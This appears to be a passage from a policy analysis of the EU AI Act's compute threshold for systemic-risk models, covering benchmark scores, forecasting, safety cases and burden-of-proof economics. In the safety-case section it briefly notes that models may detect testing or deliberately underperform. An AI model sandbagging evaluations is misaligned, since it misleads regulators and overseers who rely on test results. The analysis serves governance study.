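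No threshold can correct a ranking error of this kind. A threshold between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, in the strict class and leave GPT-5 out. If both models are above 10^25, the Act treats them alike and the error has no legal effect, but it might have one at a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would put both models below 10^26, so a regulator using that threshold would have missed OpenAI's leading model. But tmychow assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^26, which leaves GPT-5's position uncertain.

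### Compute as a filter and Hooker's critique

Heim and Koessler's initial filter is meant to give regulators visibility and make companies investigate their models' risks. Many false positives are acceptable if a later, more accurate check can easily remove them. Heim and Koessler considered measures such as risk estimates and capability tests better guides to danger, but too slow or difficult for an initial filter. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now, arguing that the quantity of training data is a worse one, and proposes an optional alternative based on capabilities.

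Heim and Koessler's case for counting only the main training run is weaker now that developers have obtained large gains from later training, as with GPT-5 and R1. The Act's cumulative count includes the compute used in later training, but a small amount of compute can still improve a model greatly. Their broader argument has held up better, since no competing measure is available before training begins.

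Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, that smaller models often beat larger ones, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. She also expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real challenges but had overlooked the limited purpose a threshold can serve.

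Erben and colleagues concede to Hooker that smaller models will reach capabilities that once needed more compute, and that regulators should explain their thresholds better. They reply that the Commission can designate capable models below the threshold and update the threshold regularly. But by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a designation or an update. Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds has therefore applied to the EU so far, although the Llama results show that compute still predicts capability.

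### What the compute-threshold study recommends

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how efficient training has become. They would lower it only as a last resort, because doing so would also capture many old models. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

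Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would not meet their target for long. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that figure by the start of 2027. Erben and colleagues calculate that the threshold would have to rise with frontier compute, by a factor of four to five each year, to keep the class at a constant size. A threshold of 10^26 set in mid-2025 would then have reached 4 to 5 × 10^26 by mid-2026, close to the largest publicly known training run.

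Another option in the study is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known run. That would now be about 5 × 10^25, half the recommended figure. Companies would find it hard to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal position during training. A leading developer might also have a reason to reveal a very large run, since the higher threshold would remove its smaller models from the class.

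The study also describes a scenario in which compute thresholds would stop working because companies keep reusing existing models and improve them with additional training that takes little compute. It reports no sign of this, but the Joint Research Centre's group of experts finished its work in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 was released. OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 makes that finding less reassuring, although it does not fully match the scenario because the additional training took a lot of compute.

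### The Commission's duty to update the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold through delegated acts "when necessary", so that it reflects the state of the art. The AI Act Service Desk's text gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP.

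The Commission can start this process without a new legislative proposal, although the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Forcing the Commission to act is harder. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law set a deadline. Article 51(3) has none, and the words "when necessary" leave the Commission considerable discretion.

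Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. France has a clear interest in the change, since an increase to 10^26 FLOP would put two models from the Paris company Mistral below the threshold. Epoch estimates the training compute of Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and of Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The case for change is not only commercial, since experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism.

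The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to further criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25, and no delegated act changing it was publicly known by early December.

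### What a higher threshold would do

A higher threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The table applies three thresholds to the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a training compute figure.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Examples of models below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 | None of the 25 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
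| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3) | Also GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |

Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would mostly have removed the presumption for models that are now well behind. An increase to 10^26 in mid-2025 would also have removed it for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had introduced only that May. The table leaves out o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, because Epoch has no figure for them. The Commission should have better data from notifications, which is a reason for it to choose the new threshold itself instead of relying on public estimates.

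Raising the threshold also shifts the burden of proof. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission itself would have to find a capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and prove its capabilities, probably without a notification from the provider.

### Why a weaker proxy makes rebuttal more important

If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25, it will depend increasingly on rebuttal to correct false positives. Suppose 200 models exceed the threshold in 2028, which is near the middle of the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast, and 20 of them match the most advanced models. The presumption would then be wrong for the other 180, yet Article 52(2) allows rebuttal only "exceptionally".

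The share of models above the threshold that are high-impact also affects how much evidence a provider should need to rebut the presumption. If only one in ten is high-impact, officials should start with a 10% estimate for a typical model. Suppose a test result is five times as likely to come from a high-impact model as from an ordinary one. That result raises the estimate to about 36%, so the model is still probably a false positive. A Commission that starts from the presumption and requires manifest doubt would keep the model in the class. Whether it should do so depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on probability.

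Compute can itself support a rebuttal. Alder plans to train its model with twice the threshold amount of compute, but Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as Alder plans to use. Under its guidelines, the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a comparison with the largest current runs would be more informative when the legal test concerns the most advanced models. GPT-5 limits this argument because it shows that a developer can build a better model with less compute. Alder would still need to explain why its training methods are ordinary and support its forecast with test scores.

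Rebuttal cannot correct false negatives, for which the Commission has to rely on designation.

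## What tests can show that a capability is absent

A provider that contests the compute presumption has to prove a negative, and some negatives are much easier to prove than others. Alder could make the relative claim that its model is not among the most advanced, or the absolute claim that the model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

Once it has a model, Alder can test the relative claim by giving its model and a leading one the same questions. If the test has 500 questions and the models score 64% and 88%, the gap is 24 percentage points, give or take about five for chance. The absolute claim covers every prompt, tool and round of further training that anyone might try, so even many failures can't fully prove it, though a single success would refute it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whether a model completes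 a task also depends on the user's skill, which makes it particularly hard to be sure that a capability is absent.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, so most providers need only show that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A provider that admits its model is among the most advanced but denies that it presents systemic risk has the harder task of showing that a capability is absent.

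### A single score for general capability

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a way to test the relative claim. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under the Act.

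The regulator first chooses a set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, and should either test general capability or add a skill that the others miss. Running it should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one specialist no more than three days. The regulator should drop a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum. The study's example uses four:

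- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH level 5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, short programming problems

Hobbhahn and colleagues would add small versions of two tests of AI agents, one on fixing software bugs and one on machine-learning engineering.

The regulator then runs many models on the benchmarks and combines the results by principal component analysis. With four benchmarks, each model is a point with four coordinates. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points lie roughly along a line. The analysis puts the benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread, and finds the direction in which the points vary most. A model's position along that direction is its capability score.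 In the example, which has 33 models, this direction accounts for 69% of the variation and gives the following formula, with test results entered as fractions:

Score = 2.60*P* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *P* is the result on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *M* on MATH level 5 and *H* on HumanEval.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model on the border of the class and uses its score as the cut-off. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.5. The table shows the study's own scores, which use unrounded weights.

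| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 | Above the cut-off |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Above the cut-off |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Sets the cut-off |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Below the cut-off |
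| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | Below the cut-off |

For two of these models, the score and the compute threshold give opposite results. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 times the threshold compute but scores below the cut-off, so Meta could have cited its score in a rebuttal. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold compute but scores well above the cut-off.

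These results depend on the reference model. If the regulator chose o1-preview, only two of the 33 models, o1-preview itself and o3-mini, would qualify, and DeepSeek-V3 would not. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The method can therefore rank models, but the regulator still has to decide how many count as "the most advanced".

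A provider could stop testing early to save money. In the study's illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is outside the class without further tests. The next step sets minimums of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Llama 3.1 405B misses the GPQA-diamond minimum and just meets the MATH one. The study does not make clear whether a model must miss both to be outside the class.

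Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. Their own example was already due for an update when the study came out in October 2025, because it reflects the state of the field that February. Regular updates would also let providers of ageing models show that the frontier had moved past them.

### Where the score can mislead

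A single score hides unusual strengths. A model could be average in most subjects but match the leading models in virology, and a basket of tests that omits virology would not reveal this. Adding a virology test would help only a little, because its result would be combined with all the others.

Results close to the cut-off are also unreliable. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above. Chance in the selection of questions could easily account for a difference of four. Such a result might satisfy a regulator that asks only whether a model is above or below the cut-off, but it could hardly "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

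Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the benchmarks. Removing one of the four reversed the order of only 3–4% of model pairs, and removing two reversed 6–10%. These results suggest that the ranking as a whole is fairly stable, but near the cut-off a single reversal can change a provider's legal duties.

Faulty testing is a more serious problem. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer said roughly matched OpenAI's o1, came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The study reports this failure and presents the example only as a proof of concept. Its data also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH level 5, the same as o1-preview, which is almost certainly another error. If a provider submitted a result like R1's in good faith, the Commission would need the test transcripts to see what had gone wrong.

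A provider contesting classification also has a reason to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. If the regulator used the provider's stated method and got substantially better results, the regulator's results would prevail. Marketing provides a further check, since a provider that advertises a high score to customers would struggle to justify submitting a low one to the Commission.

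### Forecasting scores before training

Alder has no finished model to test when it notifies the Commission in March, so it has to forecast the model's scores. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Alder can fit this curve to its small models' scores and use it to predict the planned model's score.

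Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods against past results. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next one. Forecasts from compute alone had a typical error of 12 percentage points. The best method predicted a general capability score from the release date, then the benchmark result from that score, with a typical error of 8 points.

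Suppose Alder's forecast of 64% has a typical error of 12 points and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that its model reaches the leader's 88% is then about 2%. If the leader scored 76%, the chance would be about 16%. A forecast that is not very precise can therefore still be convincing when the gap between it and the leader's score is wide.

Alder's real error could be smaller because it is forecasting from its own models, trained by the same method, which removes the differences between developers. But it could also be larger, because Pimpale and colleagues predicted only the next group of models, sometimes over periods as short as two months, while Alder is extending its curve by a factor of 20 in compute.

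*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) suggests that forecasting across a 20-fold gap in compute is manageable. In its experiment, forecasts for a 12-billion-parameter model were useful as long as they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. Errors grew when the forecasts used only smaller models. But the experiment covered one benchmark and a target model trained with 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thousandth of what Alder plans to use.

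The Commission also needs to know how far fine-tuning could lift Alder's model above the forecast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate an upper limit for each amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score that 98% of fine-tuned models do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this limit was 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH level 5.

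Zhang and colleagues then checked limits fitted to older models against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the limit, so one that Alder calculated in March could be too low by August. The researchers checked only models with publicly available weights and only within the range of compute they had already observed, so their results support an upper limit for an ordinary model better than one for a model much larger than any in the data.

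### How elicitation changes results

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Testers can improve the prompts, give the model tools or more time to reason, fine-tune it for the task, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a task in steps.

Pimpale and colleagues gave models a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages. With this scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With the best publicly known scaffold for it, the same model solved 62.2%. The difference of about 29 points is larger than the gap between Alder's forecast and the leading model.

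A provider could therefore exaggerate its model's weakness by testing it with a simple scaffold and quoting a leading model's published score, which usually reflects much more effort. Testing both models under the same conditions avoids this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models, keeping the scaffold, prompts and computing budget fixed. A relative claim doesn't require the best possible scaffold, but testers do need to check that the shared conditions suit both models, as R1's failure shows.

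An absolute claim is harder to establish because testers have to get close to the best result anyone could achieve. The result also applies only to the version they tested. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, so a report on the earlier version would have understated what the later one could do.

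### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (2024) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes several types of argument. An inability argument is a claim that a model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument relies on safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument is a claim that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm.

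The Commission's guidelines exclude arguments based on mitigations. This rules out control arguments and probably also trustworthiness arguments that depend on safety training, so a provider can argue little except that its model lacks the capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that such inability arguments will become less useful as models gain dangerous capabilities. Providers with the most advanced models are therefore the least likely to be able to prove an absolute claim, although they are the most likely to need one.

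Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer identifies the ways in which its model could cause unacceptable harm, starting with those that require the least skill. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If it cannot help even with the easiest attacks, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.
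2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which it can test safely. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. The developer measures how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, which gives it a score that would indicate dangerous help.
3. Testers run the model on these tasks, either by itself or with people using it, and show that the results stay below that score.
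4. The developer shows that the testers tried hard enough, by documenting their prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They should continue until further effort brings little improvement.

The argument can fail at any step. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. A government attacker may have private data that would make fine-tuning more effective. Testers can't check for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, which may be too late for an open model. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, which would make low scores less reliable.

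Developers can allow for some of these problems by leaving a margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes choosing a test result that shows the model is still some distance, measured in months or additional compute, from the dangerous level. The margin makes an inability argument safer but harder to establish, because a model can lack the dangerous capability and still fall inside the margin.

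Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that future work assign probabilities. Until then, an official has no clear way to tell whether an argument built on these claims shows that a model more likely than not lacks a capability, or establishes this to a higher standard.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose Alder's testers ask its model to complete a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 3%. For n independent failures, the upper bound comes from a simple equation:

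(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand failures lower the bound to 0.3%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures.

A 3% success rate can be dangerous when someone can keep trying, because 100 attempts at that rate give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice may be unable to tell a correct laboratory procedure from the wrong ones.

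The bound also assumes the trials are independent. If Alder's testers try each of ten tasks ten times, they have 100 results but much less information than 100 different tasks would give, because a model that lacks a skill a task requires will fail that task every time. And the bound applies only to the test conditions. A better scaffold or further training could raise the success rate far above 3% without contradicting the earlier result.

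### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made an inability argument for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such models, so testing only the released versions would have shown little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

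The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. To increase its biological capabilities, they then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser. They used capture-the-flag exercises to train it separately for cyberattacks.

The released model scored zero on one test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. The zero showed that the safeguards worked, but was not evidence of what the model could do without them. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Having it answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores further on the two tests where the researchers tried this.

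Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

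OpenAI based much of its claim on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" level. It could then argue that a model no more capable than o3 was below that level too. This is a sensible shortcut, but it depends on the judgement about o3 being right. California's SB 1047 would have allowed similar reasoning from a reference model, with the same risk of repeating an earlier mistake.

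A smaller provider would struggle to repeat these tests. OpenAI used its own best training methods, specialist data and a large computing budget. Even $1 million is a lot for a company like Alder, given that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. The AI Act does not require this kind of retraining for a rebuttal, but if a provider skips it, the Commission could reasonably doubt an absolute claim that an open model lacks a capability.

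### What general benchmarks leave out

General benchmarks cannot replace such tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six of them, including MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with the capabilities and harmful tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions, after checking its classifications against those of human experts on a sample of 597.

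Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

| Systemic risk | Share of questions relevant to it |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% |
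| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high because it includes every question that Prandi and colleagues classed as a test of "hallucination", the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Most of these are ordinary exam questions that a model might get wrong. The low figures also depend on strict classification, since MMLU has whole sections on virology and computer security that a looser classification could count.

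The researchers left out coding tests, and none of the six benchmarks specifically tests for dangerous capabilities. Their results therefore show that common general benchmarks measure these dangers poorly, though other available tests may do better. A low MMLU score can help Alder show that its model trails the leaders, but it is almost no evidence that the model is unable to help with a cyberattack.

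*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" based on both general capability and safety benchmark results. All models would first take relatively cheap capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, or whose developers intended them for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers.

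The proposal does not specify how the two triggers combine. If a model had to meet both, a highly capable model could avoid designation by passing the safety tests, which would make rebuttal easier. If either were enough, the class would also include weaker models with dangerous tendencies. Vanschoren seems to favour the broader version, because he wants to include models that are dangerous but not among the most capable. Article 51(1)(a) covers only high-impact capabilities, so under the present Act the Commission would have to designate such models individually or find another legal basis.

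Safety benchmarks would be weak evidence for a rebuttal. Vanschoren says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AI Luminate, one of the broader frameworks, measures how well a model resists prompts for dangerous or illegal material. A good result may show only that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and the Commission's guidelines treat such training as a mitigation and disregard it.

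### Evidence at notification, after training and after release

At notification, a forecast is enough only if the model is expected to fall well short of the current leaders. Alder should forecast scores on several benchmarks from models within a factor of 100 of the planned compute, account for tools and fine-tuning, and give both a most likely score and an upper estimate. If the upper estimate is still well below the leaders' scores, the forecast could reasonably be enough for a rebuttal. A claim that the model lacks the capability altogether is very unlikely to succeed at this stage, because nobody can retrain or attack the model before it exists.

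After training, Alder can test its model and the leading models under the same conditions, then give the Commission the transcripts and access to repeat the tests. This comparison is the strongest evidence a provider can offer, and a gap of 24 points across a range of benchmarks should satisfy even the "manifestly" test. For an absolute claim, careful retraining and testing might rule out one kind of harm with reasonable confidence, but the provider would still have to address the other systemic risks, including those for which few good tests exist.

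After release, outside researchers can compare the model with its competitors, which makes the relative claim easier to trust. Experience gives less support to the absolute claim, because people who misuse a model have reason to hide it. A year without reports is therefore weak evidence, though one documented case of serious misuse could refute the claim. The relative claim also tends to get stronger as the leading models improve, but by then a provider classified by compute has no clear procedure under the Act for presenting it.

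## Arguments over who should bear the burden of proof

Because Alder must notify the Commission before it has a model to test, whichever party has the burden of proof may lose for lack of evidence, even if it is right. Lawyers and economists have worked out when it makes sense for each party to bear that risk, but mostly for disputes where the evidence already exists.

### The cost of producing evidence

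*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats the burden of proof, meaning only the burden of production, as a way to save money. In its model, a court wants to know whether something happened, such as a surgeon's carelessness. Both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can present it at a cost. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, since otherwise it would spend money and still lose. The other side presents nothing, because if the evidence favours it, the side with the burden will stay silent and lose.

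The expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore the probability that this party is right, multiplied by its cost of proof. The court should choose the party for which the result is lower. Applied to AI, the provider should have the burden if

(1 − p) × provider's cost < p × Commission's cost

where p is the probability that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities.

In the earlier hypothetical, 20 of the 200 models above the threshold are high-impact. Suppose proof costs a provider one unit and the Commission four, because the Commission's staff have to get access to the model and learn how it works. If providers have the burden, the 180 with ordinary models spend a total of 180 units. If the Commission has it, proving the other 20 cases costs 80, so the Commission should have the burden even though each case costs it more. If 160 of the 200 models were high-impact,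 the totals would be 40 for providers and 640 for the Commission, and providers should have the burden. On this reasoning, a presumption that was efficient when it covered mostly high-impact models becomes wasteful as the share of ordinary models grows.

Hay and Spier find the same two factors, probability and the cost of producing evidence, in American practice. If a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, courts make the surgeon produce evidence of care, since careful surgeons almost never leave one behind. In the Tax Court, taxpayers have to produce evidence against the tax authority because they have the records. The compute presumption relies on both factors. The probability factor weakens as the threshold ages, but the provider still has better access to the evidence.

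The model's main assumption fails for AI because the Commission does not know which 20 AI models are high-impact, and might have to test all 200 to find out, at a cost of 800. Hay and Spier similarly argue that a court that investigates for itself has to gather evidence whether or not the event occurred, so relying on a well-informed party is usually cheaper. The Commission could reduce its costs by running public benchmarks first and examining only the AI models that did well, but it would still need more resources than the simple formula suggests.

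In March, Alder does not know the answer either. In a companion article, Hay extended the analysis to parties who are unsure whether their case has merit, and he considers this uncertainty critical to how the burden is best used. Alder knows much more than the Commission once the model is finished. Before training, its advantage consists mainly of results from smaller models, which it can hand over with little effort.

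Hay and Spier also assume that the court sees all the evidence or none of it, because if one side presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. The Commission, however, cannot supply test results it has never seen.

### When silence is informative

A provider that offers no evidence may be revealing something about its model. The classic sources for this idea are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom analyses a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. If reporting is free and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the decision-maker should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

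Suppose five providers have models with capability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each wants the regulator to think its model is weak. If the regulator assumes that a silent provider has an average model, with a score of 60, the providers at 20 and 40 will disclose their scores. The average of the remaining three is 80, so the provider at 60 discloses too. The last two average 90, so the provider at 80 also discloses. Only the provider at 100 stays silent, and the regulator can infer that its model is the strongest.

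Article 51(2) makes this scepticism law, since the Commission treats a model as high-impact if its provider says nothing. If the theory held, all providers of ordinary models would rebut the presumption, which would remove most of the false positives.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Rebuttal costs money, and a provider may find it cheaper to comply, especially if it already has the necessary procedures for a stronger model. Rebuttal can also be embarrassing. Unlike a salesman, who pleases his customers by proving that his product is good, Alder would have to tell the Commission that its model is mediocre while telling customers that it is excellent. The filing is confidential, but customers could notice that Alder's model is missing once the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models.

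The Commission cannot tell which tests a provider ran but did not report, and a provider that does not know how capable its model will be has no conclusive evidence to disclose. A silent provider might therefore have a strong model, an ordinary model whose designation is not worth contesting, or no reliable evidence yet. The Commission could infer more from silence if it named a set of inexpensive tests for finished models, since any provider could then run them and the Commission would know which results it should receive.

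### Weighing the two kinds of error

Hay and Spier ask who should produce evidence. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should be, and argues that the answer depends on how the decision affects people's conduct and welfare. Kaplow doubts the usual justification for the more-probable-than-not standard, that errors in either direction are equally bad. Doctors, for example, do not use a 50% rule. They may recommend a harmless vitamin to a patient who probably does not need it, but want near certainty before recommending a dangerous cancer treatment.

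For most lawsuits, Kaplow is mainly concerned with how the standard of proof affects people before they act. A low standard deters more harmful conduct but also discourages harmless conduct that a court might mistake for it. Licensing is simpler because the decision directly controls what happens next. The right standard for licensing depends on the numbers of harmful and harmless applicants, how well the evidence separates them, and how serious each kind of error is. An examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

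High stakes alone do not justify a strict standard. As Kaplow points out, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number does not change the balance. Someone who wants providers to meet a very demanding standard has to show that missing a high-impact model is much worse than regulating an ordinary one unnecessarily.

Classification resembles licensing but is milder, because Alder can still release its model if the Commission classifies it. The net harm of a false positive is the burden of the extra duties, minus any safety benefit they bring even for an ordinary model. The harm of a false negative is the harm those duties would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model causes. Nobody has reliable figures for either.

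The prospect of classification also changes what companies do beforehand. Kaplow calls such situations mixed cases, and notes that the chance of being refused approval can discourage investment in new drugs. An AI company might similarly train a smaller model to stay below the threshold, or forgo further training that would take a model above it.

### A worked decision

Suppose that leaving a high-impact model out of the class costs nine units and classifying an ordinary model costs one. If the probability that a model is high-impact is p, leaving it out has an expected cost of 9p and classifying it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The Commission should classify the model when 9p is greater than 1 − p:

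p > 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1

It should therefore keep a model in the class unless it is at least 90% likely to be ordinary.

Suppose the provider can test its model against the leading ones, and the model passes if it scores far enough below them. Suppose also that 90% of ordinary models pass, but so do 20% of high-impact models, which can happen when testers do not bring out a model's full abilities.

If 30 of 100 models above the threshold are high-impact, six of those 30 pass the test, along with 63 of the 70 ordinary models. About 9% of the 69 models that pass are then high-impact, which is below the cut-off, so a pass is enough to rebut the presumption. If 90 of the 100 models are high-impact, 18 of those pass, along with nine of the ten ordinary models. About 67% of the models that pass are then high-impact, so a pass is not enough.

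| Probability of high-impact capabilities before the test | After a pass | Decision after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Leave out | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | Leave out | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | Classify | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | Classify | 0.99 |

A single pass is enough to bring the probability below 0.1 when it starts below one third. A provider whose probability starts at 0.9 would need three passes on independent tests, and in practice more, because results on general benchmarks tend to be correlated.

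As the threshold ages and compute becomes a weaker proxy, the starting probability that a model is high-impact falls, so a test result that was once inadequate should therefore become sufficient. If the Commission keeps asking for the same amount of evidence, it will reject more rebuttals that it should accept. In the earlier example, with 20 high-impact models out of 200, the starting probability is exactly 0.1. At these costs, the Commission would gain nothing by classifying a typical model, even without a test result.

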